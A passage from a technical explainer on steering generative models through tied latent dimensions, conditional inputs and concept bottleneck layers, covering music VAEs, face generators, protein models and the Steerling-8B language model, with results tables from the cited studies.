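Unlike the pairwise penalty, this pointwise penalty gives the dimension a scale. If the three melodies above were the whole training set, the mean would be 5.67 notes and the standard deviation 2.49. The targets for 3, 5 and 9 notes would be −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. A user who wants 8 notes sets the dimension to (8 − 5.67)/2.49 ≈ 0.94.

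The two penalties can push the same melody in opposite directions. Melody B, at −0.1, is above its target of −0.27, so the pointwise penalty moves it down, whereas the pairwise penalty moved it up to place it above A.

But exact targets can conflict with the KL term, which pulls every dimension towards the symmetrical bell curve of the prior. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation shifts and stretches a distribution but doesn't change its shape, and many properties are not normally distributed. If most melodies have a low value and a few have very high ones, the tied dimension will be lopsided in the same way. According to Pettenò and colleagues, the pointwise penalty works well as long as the property is normally distributed.

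### The penalty against the prior

Pettenò and colleagues measured this conflict on about 10 million four-bar melodies extracted from a public collection of 176,581 music files. They tied one property per model (contour, rhythm complexity or pitch range). They used the pointwise penalty, the pairwise penalty with δ = 10, and their own new penalty, which uses the Box-Cox transform. Training each combination at two values of γ gave 18 models. The weight β on the KL term rose to 0.001 during training. The weak γ was also 0.001, and the strong γ was 1, as in Pati and Lerch's music models.

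The two main results for each model come from encoding and decoding 22,000 test melodies. The first is the Spearman correlation between the tied dimension and the property of the decoded melodies. The second is the overlap between the distribution of the tied dimension and the standard normal prior, measured as the area that lies under both curves. An overlap of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. An overlap of 0.44 means that 56% of one distribution would have to move to match the other.

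Each cell of the table gives the rank correlation followed by the overlap.

| Penalty | γ | Contour | Rhythm complexity | Pitch range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.001 | 0.40 / 0.88 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.45 / 0.88 |
| Pairwise | 0.001 | 0.53 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.95 | 0.66 / 0.86 |
| Box-Cox | 0.001 | 0.54 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.91 | 0.40 / 0.90 |
| Pointwise | 1 | >0.99 / 0.44 | >0.99 / 0.79 | >0.99 / 0.78 |
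| Pairwise | 1 | >0.99 / 0.60 | >0.99 / 0.67 | >0.99 / 0.79 |
| Box-Cox | 1 | >0.99 / 0.92 | >0.99 / 0.88 | >0.99 / 0.95 |

At the weak setting, the tied dimension stayed close to the prior but followed the property too loosely for fine control. At the strong setting, all three penalties produced an almost perfect order, but the two older ones also moved the distribution far from the prior. Raising γ gradually during training, in step with β, made no real difference.

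A rough calculation suggests why the weak setting was too weak. Suppose that the encoder uses a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 for each melody in the tied dimension, and that the means vary enough to give the dimension an overall variance of 1. The KL term for this dimension then averages −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 per melody, or 0.0023 after multiplying by β. The pairwise penalty averages 1 if the dimension carries no information about the property, and is close to 0 if the dimension orders the melodies perfectly by that property. With γ = 0.001, a perfect order therefore lowers the loss by at most 0.001, less than half of what the KL term adds. With γ = 1, it lowers the loss by about 1, and the KL term is negligible by comparison.

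The 2.3 in the KL term comes from the information the dimension carries, which a precise slider needs. Averaged over the training set, the KL term also increases with any difference between a dimension's overall distribution and the prior, and this part is avoidable. In principle, the pairwise penalty allows the model to avoid it, because the penalty leaves the spacing free and the examples could form a bell curve. In practice, only the KL term favours that arrangement, and at the strong setting it has a thousandth of the penalty's weight. The free spacing may still explain why the pairwise penalty gave a better order than the pointwise one at the weak setting on all three properties. Pettenò and colleagues likewise suggest that an ordering requirement is easier to reconcile with the KL term than exact targets are.

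The same conflict occurs outside music. *An Explainable Framework for the Relationship between Dementia and Metabolism Patterns* describes a VAE for brain scans with eight latent dimensions and a penalty based on Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Too much weight on the penalty left the latent space uninformative, and too little gave no pattern that correlated with dementia.

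### Why the mismatch matters for sampling

A user who only edits existing melodies may never notice a poor match with the prior, because the encoder supplies the starting values. For new melodies, the values are drawn from the prior, and the decoder may not have been trained on them. Consider a property with an exponential distribution, where the lowest values are the most common and higher values are increasingly rare. The pointwise penalty gave the contour dimension this shape. After standardisation, an exponential property has no values below −1, but 16% of draws from a standard normal fall there, so about that share of new melodies would start from a value of the tied dimension that no training example had.

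According to Pettenò and colleagues, one can get around this by encoding a representative set of melodies to estimate the real distribution of the tied dimension, then sampling from that distribution instead of the prior. This adds a step and loses the convenience of a VAE in which every dimension has the same known range.

Another experiment by the same researchers shows that setting the tied dimension to the wrong values can give very poor results. *Conditional Diffusion as Latent Constraints for Controllable Symbolic Music Generation* (Pettenò, Mezza and Bernardini, 2025) set the dimension from the property values of real melodies and measured how far the generated melodies were from real ones, with lower scores being better. A model with no tied dimension scored 41.4 when sampled from its prior. The pairwise penalty gave worse scores for three of the four properties, at worst 87.8 for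 rhythm complexity, and the pointwise penalty gave worse scores for two. The unknown spacing of the pairwise penalty also hurt control, since the correlation between the requested and generated pitch ranges was only 0.004. These figures combine several possible faults, so they don't isolate the effect of the mismatch with the prior. They show, however, that a model can have a nearly perfect rank correlation and still give poor results when someone has to choose the latent value.

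### Reshaping the property

The remedy in Pettenò and colleagues is to change the shape of the property before tying it. If the target values already follow a bell curve, a dimension that matches them also matches the prior, and the two parts of the loss no longer pull towards different shapes. They use the Box-Cox transform, a standard tool in statistics from 1964:

*g*(*a*) = ((*a* + λ₂)^λ₁ − 1)/λ₁, or ln(*a* + λ₂) if λ₁ = 0.

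The power λ₁ controls the shape of the transform. A value of 1 leaves the shape of the property's distribution unchanged, 0.5 works like a square root, and 0 gives the logarithm. The lower the power, the more strongly the transform pulls in a long upper tail. The shift λ₂ keeps *a* + λ₂ positive, so the transform can handle zeros. Before training, a program tries a range of shifts, fits the best power for each, and keeps the pair that brings the property's distribution closest to normal. The transformed values are then standardised as before, and the pointwise penalty compares them with the tied dimension.

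The three melodies have 3, 5 and 9 notes, so the gaps between the counts are 2 and 4. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0, the transformed values are 1.10, 1.61 and 2.20, with nearly even gaps of 0.51 and 0.59. Standardising these values gives targets of about −1.20, −0.06 and 1.25.

The transform is also reversible, so a user can still work in numbers of notes. When the user asks for 8 notes, the program takes the logarithm of 8, standardises it, and sets the dimension to 0.99. Conversely, a value of 0 corresponds to about 5 notes, 1 to about 8 and 2 to nearly 13. Equal steps along the slider no longer add equal numbers of notes, but the program can calculate how many each step should add.

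With the strong setting, the Box-Cox version kept its rank correlation above 0.99 and had an overlap with the prior of 0.88 to 0.95, compared with 0.44 to 0.79 for the older penalties. The lowest overlap was for rhythm complexity, perhaps partly because this property takes only discrete values, and no transform of this kind can spread out melodies that share the same value. The Box-Cox transform would not change the pairwise penalty, because it preserves order and therefore the signs of the differences, which are all that penalty depends on.

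Each of the eighteen combinations had only one run. Given how much the random seed mattered in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues, small differences in the table deserve little weight. The improvement in overlap at the strong setting is larger, though, and appears for all three properties. The rank correlations also need caution, because they come from melodies that went through the encoder, where all the latent values change together, rather than from changing the tied dimension alone.

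Pettenò and colleagues tied only one property at a time and left models with several tied properties to future work. Reshaping each property separately gives each tied dimension the right distribution, but the prior also requires the dimensions to be independent, and properties often aren't. In Pati and Lerch's folk melodies, rhythmic complexity and note density had a correlation of about 0.89. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) prove in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* that, for linear transformations of a latent space, forcing the dimensions to be uncorrelated generally weakens their match with correlated properties.

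## How can a property be given its own input or layer inside the generator?

Attribute regularisation uses a latent dimension that the model would have anyway. A developer can instead give the property its own part of the network, either an extra input that the user sets or an internal layer with named units. An input is easier to add, but the network may learn to ignore it.

### Feeding the property in

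The decoder *g* of a conditional VAE receives the latent vector *z* together with the property *y*, for example 1 for a face with glasses and 0 for a face without. Training minimises the usual VAE loss, with *g*(*z*, *y*) in place of *g*(*z*). To remove someone's glasses, a user encodes the photograph, changes *y* from 1 to 0, and decodes. A conditional GAN also feeds *y* to the generator along with the noise. Its discriminator receives each image with its label, so it can reject a face without glasses that is labelled "glasses". In an auxiliary classifier GAN (ACGAN), the discriminator predicts the label from the image, as well as whether the image is real.

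But a photograph of someone in glasses shows the glasses, and the encoder may well put them in *z*. Since *y* is always the true label during training, the decoder can then do just as well using *z* alone. Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) report in *Fader Networks* that without further constraints the decoder learns to ignore *y*, so changing it has no effect. Hadjeres and Nielsen (2019) give the same reason in *Variation Network* for constraining their own model.

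A VAE has some protection against storing a second copy of the property in *z*. If the property is an evenly split yes-or-no one, the copy adds as much as ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the KL term, and it doesn't improve the reconstruction if the decoder already uses *y*. A plain autoencoder has no KL term, so its loss doesn't penalize encoding the glasses in *z* as well.

### Taking the property out of the other latents

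Lample and colleagues used a plain autoencoder and added an adversary, a second network that tries to predict *y* from *z*. The encoder and decoder minimise

‖*g*(*z*, *y*) − *x*‖² − λ ln *P*(1 − *y* | *z*),

where *P*(1 − *y* | *z*) is the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong label. Suppose the adversary is 90% sure that a face has glasses, and it does. The second term is then −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, before multiplying by λ. If the encoder hides the glasses so well that the adversary is at 50%, the term drops to 0.69. The encoder could lower it further by making the adversary confidently wrong, but the adversary keeps training too and would simply reverse its guesses. Once *z* no longer reveals the glasses, the decoder has to get them from *y*.

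If the weight λ is too large, *z* loses other information about the face and the images become blurry, but if it is too small, changing *y* has little effect. Lample and colleagues raised λ from 0 to only 0.0001 over 500,000 training steps, and they describe this gradual increase as critical.

They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and compared it with IcGAN, a conditional GAN with a separate encoder. Paid online workers judged whether each image was a real photograph and whether, for example, the person in it was smiling. Each cell below gives the percentage of images that workers took for real, followed by the percentage in which they saw the intended value of the attribute.

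| Images | Mouth open or closed | Smile | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.6 / 89.0 | 87.0 / 88.3 | 88.6 / 97.6 |
| Fader Network, unchanged | 88.4 / 91.8 | 75.2 / 90.1 | 78.8 / 94.5 |
| Fader Network, attribute swapped | 79.0 / 66.2 | 31.4 / 97.1 | 45.3 / 76.6 |
| IcGAN, unchanged | 22.7 / 88.1 | 21.7 / 91.7 | 14.8 / 86.2 |
| IcGAN, attribute swapped | 11.4 / 10.1 | 22.9 / 9.9 | 9.6 / 47.5 |

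The IcGAN figures for mouths and smiles are what we would expect if the generator ignored the input. For smiles, workers saw the original value in 91.7% of the unchanged images and the new value in only 9.9% of the swapped ones, close to the 8.3% expected if the swap had done nothing. The Fader Network changed the smile almost every time, but fewer than a third of the results passed for real photographs. Lample and colleagues did not test whether the person stayed recognisable, because they saw no sign of a problem.

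A yes-or-no input also can't specify what kind of glasses to draw. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (Klys, Snell and Zemel, 2018) therefore gives each label its own two-dimensional latent space, *w*, whose prior depends on the label. Faces without glasses are centered on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.1, and faces with glasses are centered on (3, 3) with a standard deviation of 1. A user can pick different points in the second region to get different frames or sunglasses.

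The rest of the latent vector, *z*, should contain nothing about the label, so this Conditional Subspace VAE also minimises the mutual information between the two:

*I*(*y*; *z*) = *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* | *z*).

The data fix *H*(*y*), the overall uncertainty about the label, so minimising *I* means making *H*(*y* | *z*), the uncertainty that remains once *z* is known, as large as possible. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, so a further network estimates the label's probability from *z*, and the encoder learns to keep that estimate uncertain. An estimate of 90% leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while 50% leaves a full bit. In practice this is an adversary much like the one in a Fader Network, although here it follows from a condition on the probabilities of the model. (Hadjeres and Nielsen use yet another adversary, which sees *z* together with a value of the attribute and judges whether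 the two come from the same example. It works for continuous attributes as well as labels.)

Klys and colleagues changed the attribute in test images and had a classifier check the result:

| Model | Facial expression | Glasses | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 19.1% | 25.0% | 49.8% |
| Conditional VAE | 63.0% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| Conditional VAE with adversary | 62.3% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
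| Conditional Subspace VAE | 76.2% | 99.6% | 97.8% |

Here the conditional VAE did not ignore its input, and adding an adversary didn't help. This seems to contradict Lample and colleagues, but their autoencoder had no KL term, which may explain most of the difference. The improvement in the last row probably comes mainly from the extra capacity of *w*, since removing information from *z* made no difference on its own. Klys and colleagues also note that pushing the attribute to extreme values keeps raising the classifier's score long after the images have become poor, so they used average values instead.

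### A layer of named concepts

All these models receive the property as an external input. They can generate a smiling face on request, but when they generate a face from a random vector, nothing inside them indicates whether the face will smile. A concept bottleneck addresses this by making the network predict the property and then use its own prediction. The design comes from image classifiers. A bird classifier with a concept bottleneck first predicts concepts such as wing colour and bill shape, then predicts the species from those concepts alone.

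Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, placed such a layer inside a generator. In a VAE it is the first layer of the decoder, and in a GAN it supplies the generator's input. In a diffusion model it follows the middle block of the denoising network, where the image is at its most compressed. The layer receives a vector *h* from the part of the network before it and processes each concept in the same way. For "smiling", the steps are:

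1. A small network turns *h* into two vectors, or embeddings: *w*⁺ for a smiling version of the face and *w*⁻ for an unsmiling one.
2. Another network looks at both embeddings and predicts the probability *ĉ* that the face smiles.
3. The layer mixes the embeddings in that proportion, *w* = *ĉw*⁺ + (1 − *ĉ*)*w*⁻.
4. It joins the mixed embeddings of all the concepts with one more embedding, the unknown channel, and passes them on to the rest of the generator.

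Suppose *w*⁺ = (1.0, 0.2), *w*⁻ = (−0.4, 0.6) and *ĉ* = 0.9. The mixture is (0.86, 0.24), close to the smiling version. To remove the smile, a user replaces 0.9 with 0, and the generator receives (−0.4, 0.6). The generator's other inputs, including the unknown channel, stay the same.

The generator has an unknown channel because no list of concepts describes a face completely. A good list of concepts may be enough for a classifier to identify a species, but a generator also has to draw the background, the lighting and the shape of the nose. The unknown channel carries the information for details that the concepts leave out.

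Training minimises the sum of three losses,

*L*(task) + α*L*(concept) + β*L*(orthogonality).

The task loss is the ordinary loss for that type of generator. The concept loss compares each predicted probability with the label. If the face in the example is smiling, the prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1, while a prediction of 0.1 would give 2.3. The orthogonality loss is the average absolute cosine similarity between the unknown channel and each concept's mixed embedding. It is 0 if the vectors are at right angles and 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions. Like the adversaries, this loss is meant to stop the unknown channel from carrying a copy of a named concept, but the channel can still carry that information when the vectors are at right angles.

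The training images need concept labels, but about 20% of the labels gave the same degree of control as the full set. Training leaves out the concept loss for unlabelled images. The layer can also handle categories, with one embedding for each, and continuous properties, with a single embedding.

The layer's concept predictions can help a developer find faults. Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh, in the training data of a diffusion model. When prompted for one painter, the trained model produced the style of the other, and the developer could trace the fault to a particular concept and look for the cause in its labels. In another test, the distribution of a model's predicted probabilities showed that it had learned from random labels for "red".

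### How often does an intervention work?

To measure steerability, Ismail and colleagues trained separate classifiers that recognised each concept in real images with at least 98% accuracy. For each concept, they generated images until they had 1,000 that the classifier labelled as lacking it. They then switched the concept on, regenerated the images from the same latent vectors, and counted how many the classifier now labelled as having it.

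The test used CelebA and a collection of bird photographs. The baselines for diffusion models were two common forms of guidance. Classifier guidance uses a classifier to nudge each denoising step towards the label, and classifier-free guidance compares the network's predictions with and without the label. The table gives the average percentage of successful interventions.

| Model | Birds, 10 concepts | CelebA, 8 concepts | CelebA, 40 concepts |
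|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 5.4 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| ACGAN | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Concept bottleneck GAN | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier guidance | 2.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Concept bottleneck diffusion | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Conditional VAE | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Concept bottleneck VAE | 10.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

The bottleneck beat every conditional model in its family, and its performance fell only slightly when the number of concepts rose from 8 to 40, whereas ACGAN almost stopped working. But the success rates are low. The best is 25.6%, so about three out of four interventions failed, and for the diffusion model about six out of seven failed.

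Even these rates may slightly overstate how well the method works. Without the concept loss, nothing trains the named units to follow their labels, yet switching them on still counted as a success 11.0% of the time. Some images evidently acquire a concept just because something in them changes. In the same comparison, dropping the orthogonality loss reduced the success rate from 25.6% to 19.9%, and dropping the unknown channel reduced it to 16.5%.

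The average also depends heavily on gender, for which the concept bottleneck GAN reached 53.7%. It reached only 8.2% for an open mouth and 9.8% for high cheekbones, and ACGAN did better on both (13.5% and 11.8%). Without gender, the averages over the four other concepts with published figures are 18.6% for the bottleneck and 12.0% for ACGAN. ACGAN also did better when Ismail and colleagues changed four or five concepts at once, with 55.0% against 36.0% for five.

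The conditional models' poor results are also puzzling, because Klys and colleagues had changed glasses successfully in 96% of images with a conditional VAE, and the Fader Network had changed smiles in 97%. Those experiments used different images, with only one or a few attributes per model, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, Ismail and colleagues didn't test a Fader Network or a Conditional Subspace VAE, so their results don't show that a bottleneck gives more control than the best ways of using an input.

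The way the layer learns is one likely cause of the low rates. When a face is not smiling, *ĉ* is close to 0 and the smiling embedding *w*⁺ contributes almost nothing to the mixture, so training does little to determine what *w*⁺ should be for that face. An intervention then gives *w*⁺ its full weight for the first time.

A check by eye gave a much higher success rate. The researchers changed gender and smiling in 50 random samples from the VAE, and the images matched the requested concepts 87% of the time. The classifier-based steerability scores for the same two concepts were 14.3% and 19.4%. Much of the gap is probably due to random samples that already had the requested value. Steerability is the stricter measure because it excludes those samples.

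Adding the layer barely reduced image quality. The usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. On CelebA, the FID rose from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2, a high-quality GAN, and from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model. Without the unknown channel, the FID of the concept bottleneck GAN rose to 44.1.

### Adding concepts to a finished generator

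The layer has to be in place from the start of training, so adding one to an existing generator means retraining the whole generator. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping a trained generator frozen. The method splits the generator into two parts, *g*₁ and *g*₂, and inserts a small network, the concept-bottleneck autoencoder, between them. Its encoder *E* turns the intermediate features *v* = *g*₁(*z*) into a concept vector *c*, its decoder *D* turns *c* back into features *v*′, and *g*₂ turns these into the image.

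The concept vector has two scores for each yes-or-no concept, such as 2.1 for "smiling" and −0.7 for "not smiling", which together give a 94% probability of a smile. It also has an unknown channel of 40 numbers. To intervene, a user swaps the two scores, which lowers the probability of a smile to 6%. The user doesn't have to guess how far to move a value, because swapping keeps the scores in the range the decoder usually receives.

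Only *E* and *D* learn, from three groups of losses:

- The reconstruction losses compare *v*′ with *v*, and the image made from *v*′ with the original image, so that inserting the autoencoder changes the output as little as possible.
- The alignment loss compares the concept scores with labels that a ready-made classifier assigns to the generated image. Training therefore needs no real photographs.
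- The intervention losses apply a random swap during training. The classifier should then find the new concept in the new image and all the other concepts as before, and *E* should find the same in the new features.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a different way to intervene, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. A program searches for a small change to *v* that makes the encoder predict the desired concepts, instead of editing *c* and decoding it. The search takes 50 steps and changes each number in *v* by at most 0.1. The changed features go straight to *g*₂, so this method doesn't use the decoder *D*.

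That observation led to a simpler method, the concept controller, which is only an encoder trained with the alignment loss. It steers the generator through the same search. This search could in principle fool the encoder without meaningfully changing the image, as attacks on classifiers do. Steerability guards against this because a separate classifier has to find the concept in the finished image.

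The table shows the percentage of successful interventions. The figures for the concept bottleneck trained from scratch come from Ismail and colleagues.

| Generator and images | Trained from scratch | Autoencoder, swap | Autoencoder, search | Controller, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GAN, CelebA | 25.6 | 47.3 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| Diffusion, CelebA | 13.8 | 23.7 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| Small GAN, birds | 21.3 | 20.9 | 46.0 | 48.9 |
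| StyleGAN2, larger faces | – | 40.3 | 61.7 | 68.0 |
| StyleGAN2, larger birds | – | 10.5 | 65.1 | 44.7 |

The search is clearly a better way to intervene than swapping the scores. With the small GAN, swapping nearly doubled the earlier rate on faces but did not improve it on birds. With a diffusion model, it raised the rate on small bird images from 14.8% to 25.6%, but on StyleGAN2's larger ones it worked only about one time in ten. On CelebA, swapping did worse than the earlier model for gender (35.0% against 53.7%) and slightly worse for wavy hair.

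The comparison with Ismail and colleagues is less direct than the table suggests. Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results with the published code, so they copied the results from the paper. They also averaged over switching concepts on and off, such as making faces smile or stop smiling, while the earlier test only switched concepts on.

Good labels improved the success rate of interventions more than the intervention losses did. These losses train the decoder on changed concepts, which the original bottleneck never sees, and they helped more when the labels were poor. With labels from CLIP, a general model that scores how well an image matches a caption, they raised the success rate from 6.5% to 20.6%. With labels from a classifier trained for the purpose, they raised it only from 38.7% to 40.3%, although the images also improved. Even with the extra losses, steering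 with CLIP, which required no human labels, succeeded about half as often as steering with the trained classifier.

On the larger faces, StyleGAN2 alone had an FID of 7.66. Adding the autoencoder raised it to 9.52, a larger loss of quality than Ismail and colleagues had reported, while images steered with the controller had an FID of 7.65. (The paper's summary table pairs these FIDs with the success rates of 47.3% and 51.1%, which come from the small GAN.) On a single V100 graphics processor, training took 14 hours for the autoencoder and 6 for the controller, compared with 50 for a StyleGAN2 with a built-in bottleneck. The corresponding times for a diffusion model were 29.5, 8.3 and 240 hours. These savings apply only if the generator is already trained.

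Steerability also does not measure unwanted changes. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a face counts as a success if it starts to smile but also changes hair colour. Their user study found that people mostly agreed with the classifiers about smiles and gender, but it did not measure what else had changed.

### An interpretable model or a control method

Kulkarni and colleagues call the generator with the autoencoder an interpretable model, and the controller only a control method. The difference is whether the concept scores are used to produce the image. With the autoencoder, the image is *g*₂(*D*(*c*)), computed only from the concept vector *c*, so a high score for "smiling" helps produce the smile. The controller reads the same features, and its predictions may describe the image correctly, but the generator would produce exactly the same image without it.

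The distinction is sound but less sharp than the labels suggest. With eight yes-or-no concepts, the concept vector has 16 named scores and 40 unnamed numbers, and most of the differences between faces have to pass through the unnamed ones. Kulkarni and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated some of these numbers and found that one responded to sunglasses and another to earrings. Unsupervised models require the same naming of dimensions afterwards. The search also bypasses the decoder, so the 61.1% for the autoencoder on CelebA comes from using it as a controller. Intervening through the named concepts worked 47.3% of the time.

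### Bottlenecks and steering since 2025

Later work has developed both approaches. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) puts a concept bottleneck in the middle of the denoising network and gives it a target concept vector. The method is meant to explain a classifier by producing an image that differs in a chosen concept and checking whether the classifier's decision changes. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) applies both the bottleneck and the controller to molecules.

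*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps about 30,000 of a sparse autoencoder's learned entries and adds units for named concepts chosen in advance. In image generation, steerability was only slightly higher than with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, rising from 0.642 to 0.659 on one measure and from 0.654 to 0.664 on another.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use a frozen generator with a concept-bottleneck autoencoder to test image classifiers. They swap the scores of randomly chosen concepts, generate the changed image, and check whether a classifier's prediction changes. On bird images, predictions changed more often for classifiers with a concept bottleneck than for ordinary ones, though the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were swapped. On images of ten everyday categories, predictions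 hardly ever changed for either kind.

This kind of test depends on the interventions producing the intended changes. The bird generator was a StyleGAN with 15 concepts. In a similar setting with 10 concepts, Kulkarni and colleagues found that a swap produced the intended concept in about a tenth of the images. If the rate was similar here, many of the changed images lacked the change meant to test the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues count how many concepts flip, but the classifiers they use for this take the concept vector as input, not the finished image.

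Other researchers use steering alone, without named layers. CASteer works on the layers of a text-to-image model that connect the words of the prompt to the picture. It computes a steering vector for each of these layers at every denoising step by comparing prompts that mention a concept with prompts that don't. Adding a multiple of the vector strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept, with no retraining. *EquiSteer* (2026) uses such vectors to reduce bias in generated images.

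Nothing in the model has to predict the concept, so this kind of steering can fail in ways that a named unit might help to catch. *MidSteer* (2026) tested several methods on a widely used image generator by turning horses into motorcycles. All of them succeeded, but CASteer failed when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, because it could not determine which direction to steer in. It also failed on prompts for cows and altered pictures of dogs more than the other methods did.

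## Can a language model be built around named concepts?

Forty labels describe much of what people would mention about a photograph of a face, but no comparably short list exists for text. A language model may have to write about tax law, Mediterranean cooking or a loop in a computer program, in any tone, so a useful list of concepts runs to many thousands. No large collection of text comes with labels for them. Text is also harder to label. Language models produce it in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token depends on many properties at once. The word "goal" in a match report reflects the subject, the grammar, the tone and the words around it. The concept "football" also applies to the whole passage, so a label on the passage doesn't indicate which tokens it should influence.

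Most language models are transformers, networks that use the surrounding text to compute a vector *h*, the hidden state, for each position. The output layer has one vector *W* for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product *h*·*W*, and a higher score means a higher probability. A concept bottleneck for text usually goes between the hidden state and this output layer.

### A first step with proteins

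Proteins avoid most of these difficulties. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so a language model can treat each amino acid as a token, with a vocabulary of 33 tokens instead of 100,000. Many properties of a protein also follow from its sequence by a formula. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, built a model called CB-pLM that learns by filling in masked amino acids. It works in four steps:

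1. A transformer turns the masked protein into one vector for the whole sequence and one for each position.
2. A small network predicts 718 concepts from the whole-sequence vector. They include the protein's function and organism, which come from databases, and properties such as how strongly it repels water.
3. The model multiplies each predicted value by a learned embedding for that concept. Another network produces an unknown channel for each masked position, with an orthogonality loss like the one in the image generators.
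4. A single linear layer computes the score of every amino acid from the concepts and the unknown channel.

In this language model, a developer can look up the weight that connects a concept to an amino acid, because far fewer layers follow the bottleneck than in the image generators. If all of a concept's weights are small, setting that concept will have little effect.

To make a protein repel water less, the program finds the amino acids that matter most for that concept, masks them, lowers the concept's value, and uses the model to fill in the masked positions. Ismail and colleagues tested such interventions on 14 properties that can be checked with a formula, masking 5% of each sequence, up to 25 amino acids. The properties changed three times as much as in models that received the concepts as extra inputs. Part of this gain may come from choosing which positions to mask, since this doubled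 the effect compared with random masking. However, only one of the two baselines masked at random, and the other chose positions the same way as CB-pLM.

The bottleneck sometimes reduced quality slightly. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 150 million parameters, CB-pLM had a perplexity of 3.20 on a set of antibodies, compared with 2.97 for an ordinary model of that size. With 3 billion parameters, it reached 2.50, better than the 3.01 of ESM2, a widely used protein model, although the two differ in more than the bottleneck.

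### Bottlenecks for ordinary text

Many concept bottlenecks for text classify it but don't generate it. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), Text Bottleneck Models classify a text through concepts that another language model often proposes. *CLMN* (2025) adds concept embeddings to a pretrained model's own features, so its predictions don't have to rely on the concepts alone. *Gated Concept Adapters* learns its concept dimensions inside several layers of a transformer, without a predefined list of names.

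Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models (CB-LLMs), from 2025, can also generate text, but their concept sets are made for particular collections of texts, such as "sport" and "business" for news. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) notes that the CB-LLM tests steered only one attribute at a time, and extends the approach to combinations of attributes that never occurred together in training. For these combinations, simply inverting the concept classifier to find the generator's input values can fail without any visible sign.

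### How to label a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B is a much larger attempt. Guide Labs, the company that developed it, released it in February 2026, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest public language model that is interpretable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built it. (Two of them, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and Julius Adebayo, had also worked on the image bottlenecks and CB-pLM.)

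They first needed a list of concepts and labels for the training text. Their labelling system, Atlas, works in three stages:

1. It splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small, gives each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags. A passage about finding rare Pokémon, for example, received "gaming", "random-generation" and "informative". This produced about 14 million different tags.
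2. A program groups similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discards about 17,000 that don't hold together. Mistral Small names the rest, and several rounds of merging remove near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 entries, including about 80 for tone.
3. A smaller model learns from 2.3 million of the tagged chunks to assign these concepts to new text. It then labels the whole training collection, about 11 billion chunks and 1.5 trillion tokens.

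The labels are usable but rough. On a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), the concepts that the smaller model assigned averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted any score of 2 or more as a success, although 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. Mistral Small, which had written the tags, also gave the scores. People who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave slightly higher scores, and a separate human study found that the concept names generally made sense.

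### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It fills in a block of 64 masked positions one by one, starting where its confidence is highest, then moves on to the next block. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept often spans several tokens. The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion, and they also added the module to ordinary models that generate text from left to right.

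The module splits the hidden state into three parts,

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

The known part *k* is the sum of the named concepts' learned embeddings, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part *u* has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no names in advance. The residual ε is what remains of *h* after subtracting *k* and *u*. The unknown channel consists of *u* and ε. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position.

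Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The language loss measures how well the model predicts masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the activations with the chunk's labels. Because a label doesn't indicate which token it belongs to, the program calculates the probability that at least one masked token has the concept. For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78.
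- The reconstruction loss trains *u* to match what the correct known concepts leave out, which shrinks the residual.
- The independence loss penalizes correlation between *k* and *u*, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat the known ones.

Early in training, the true labels replace the predicted activations, so the output layer has less opportunity to get other information from them. Training also randomly drops the residual, so the model can't rely on it too much. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, but the model lost so much capability that they kept it.

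### Why a score splits exactly

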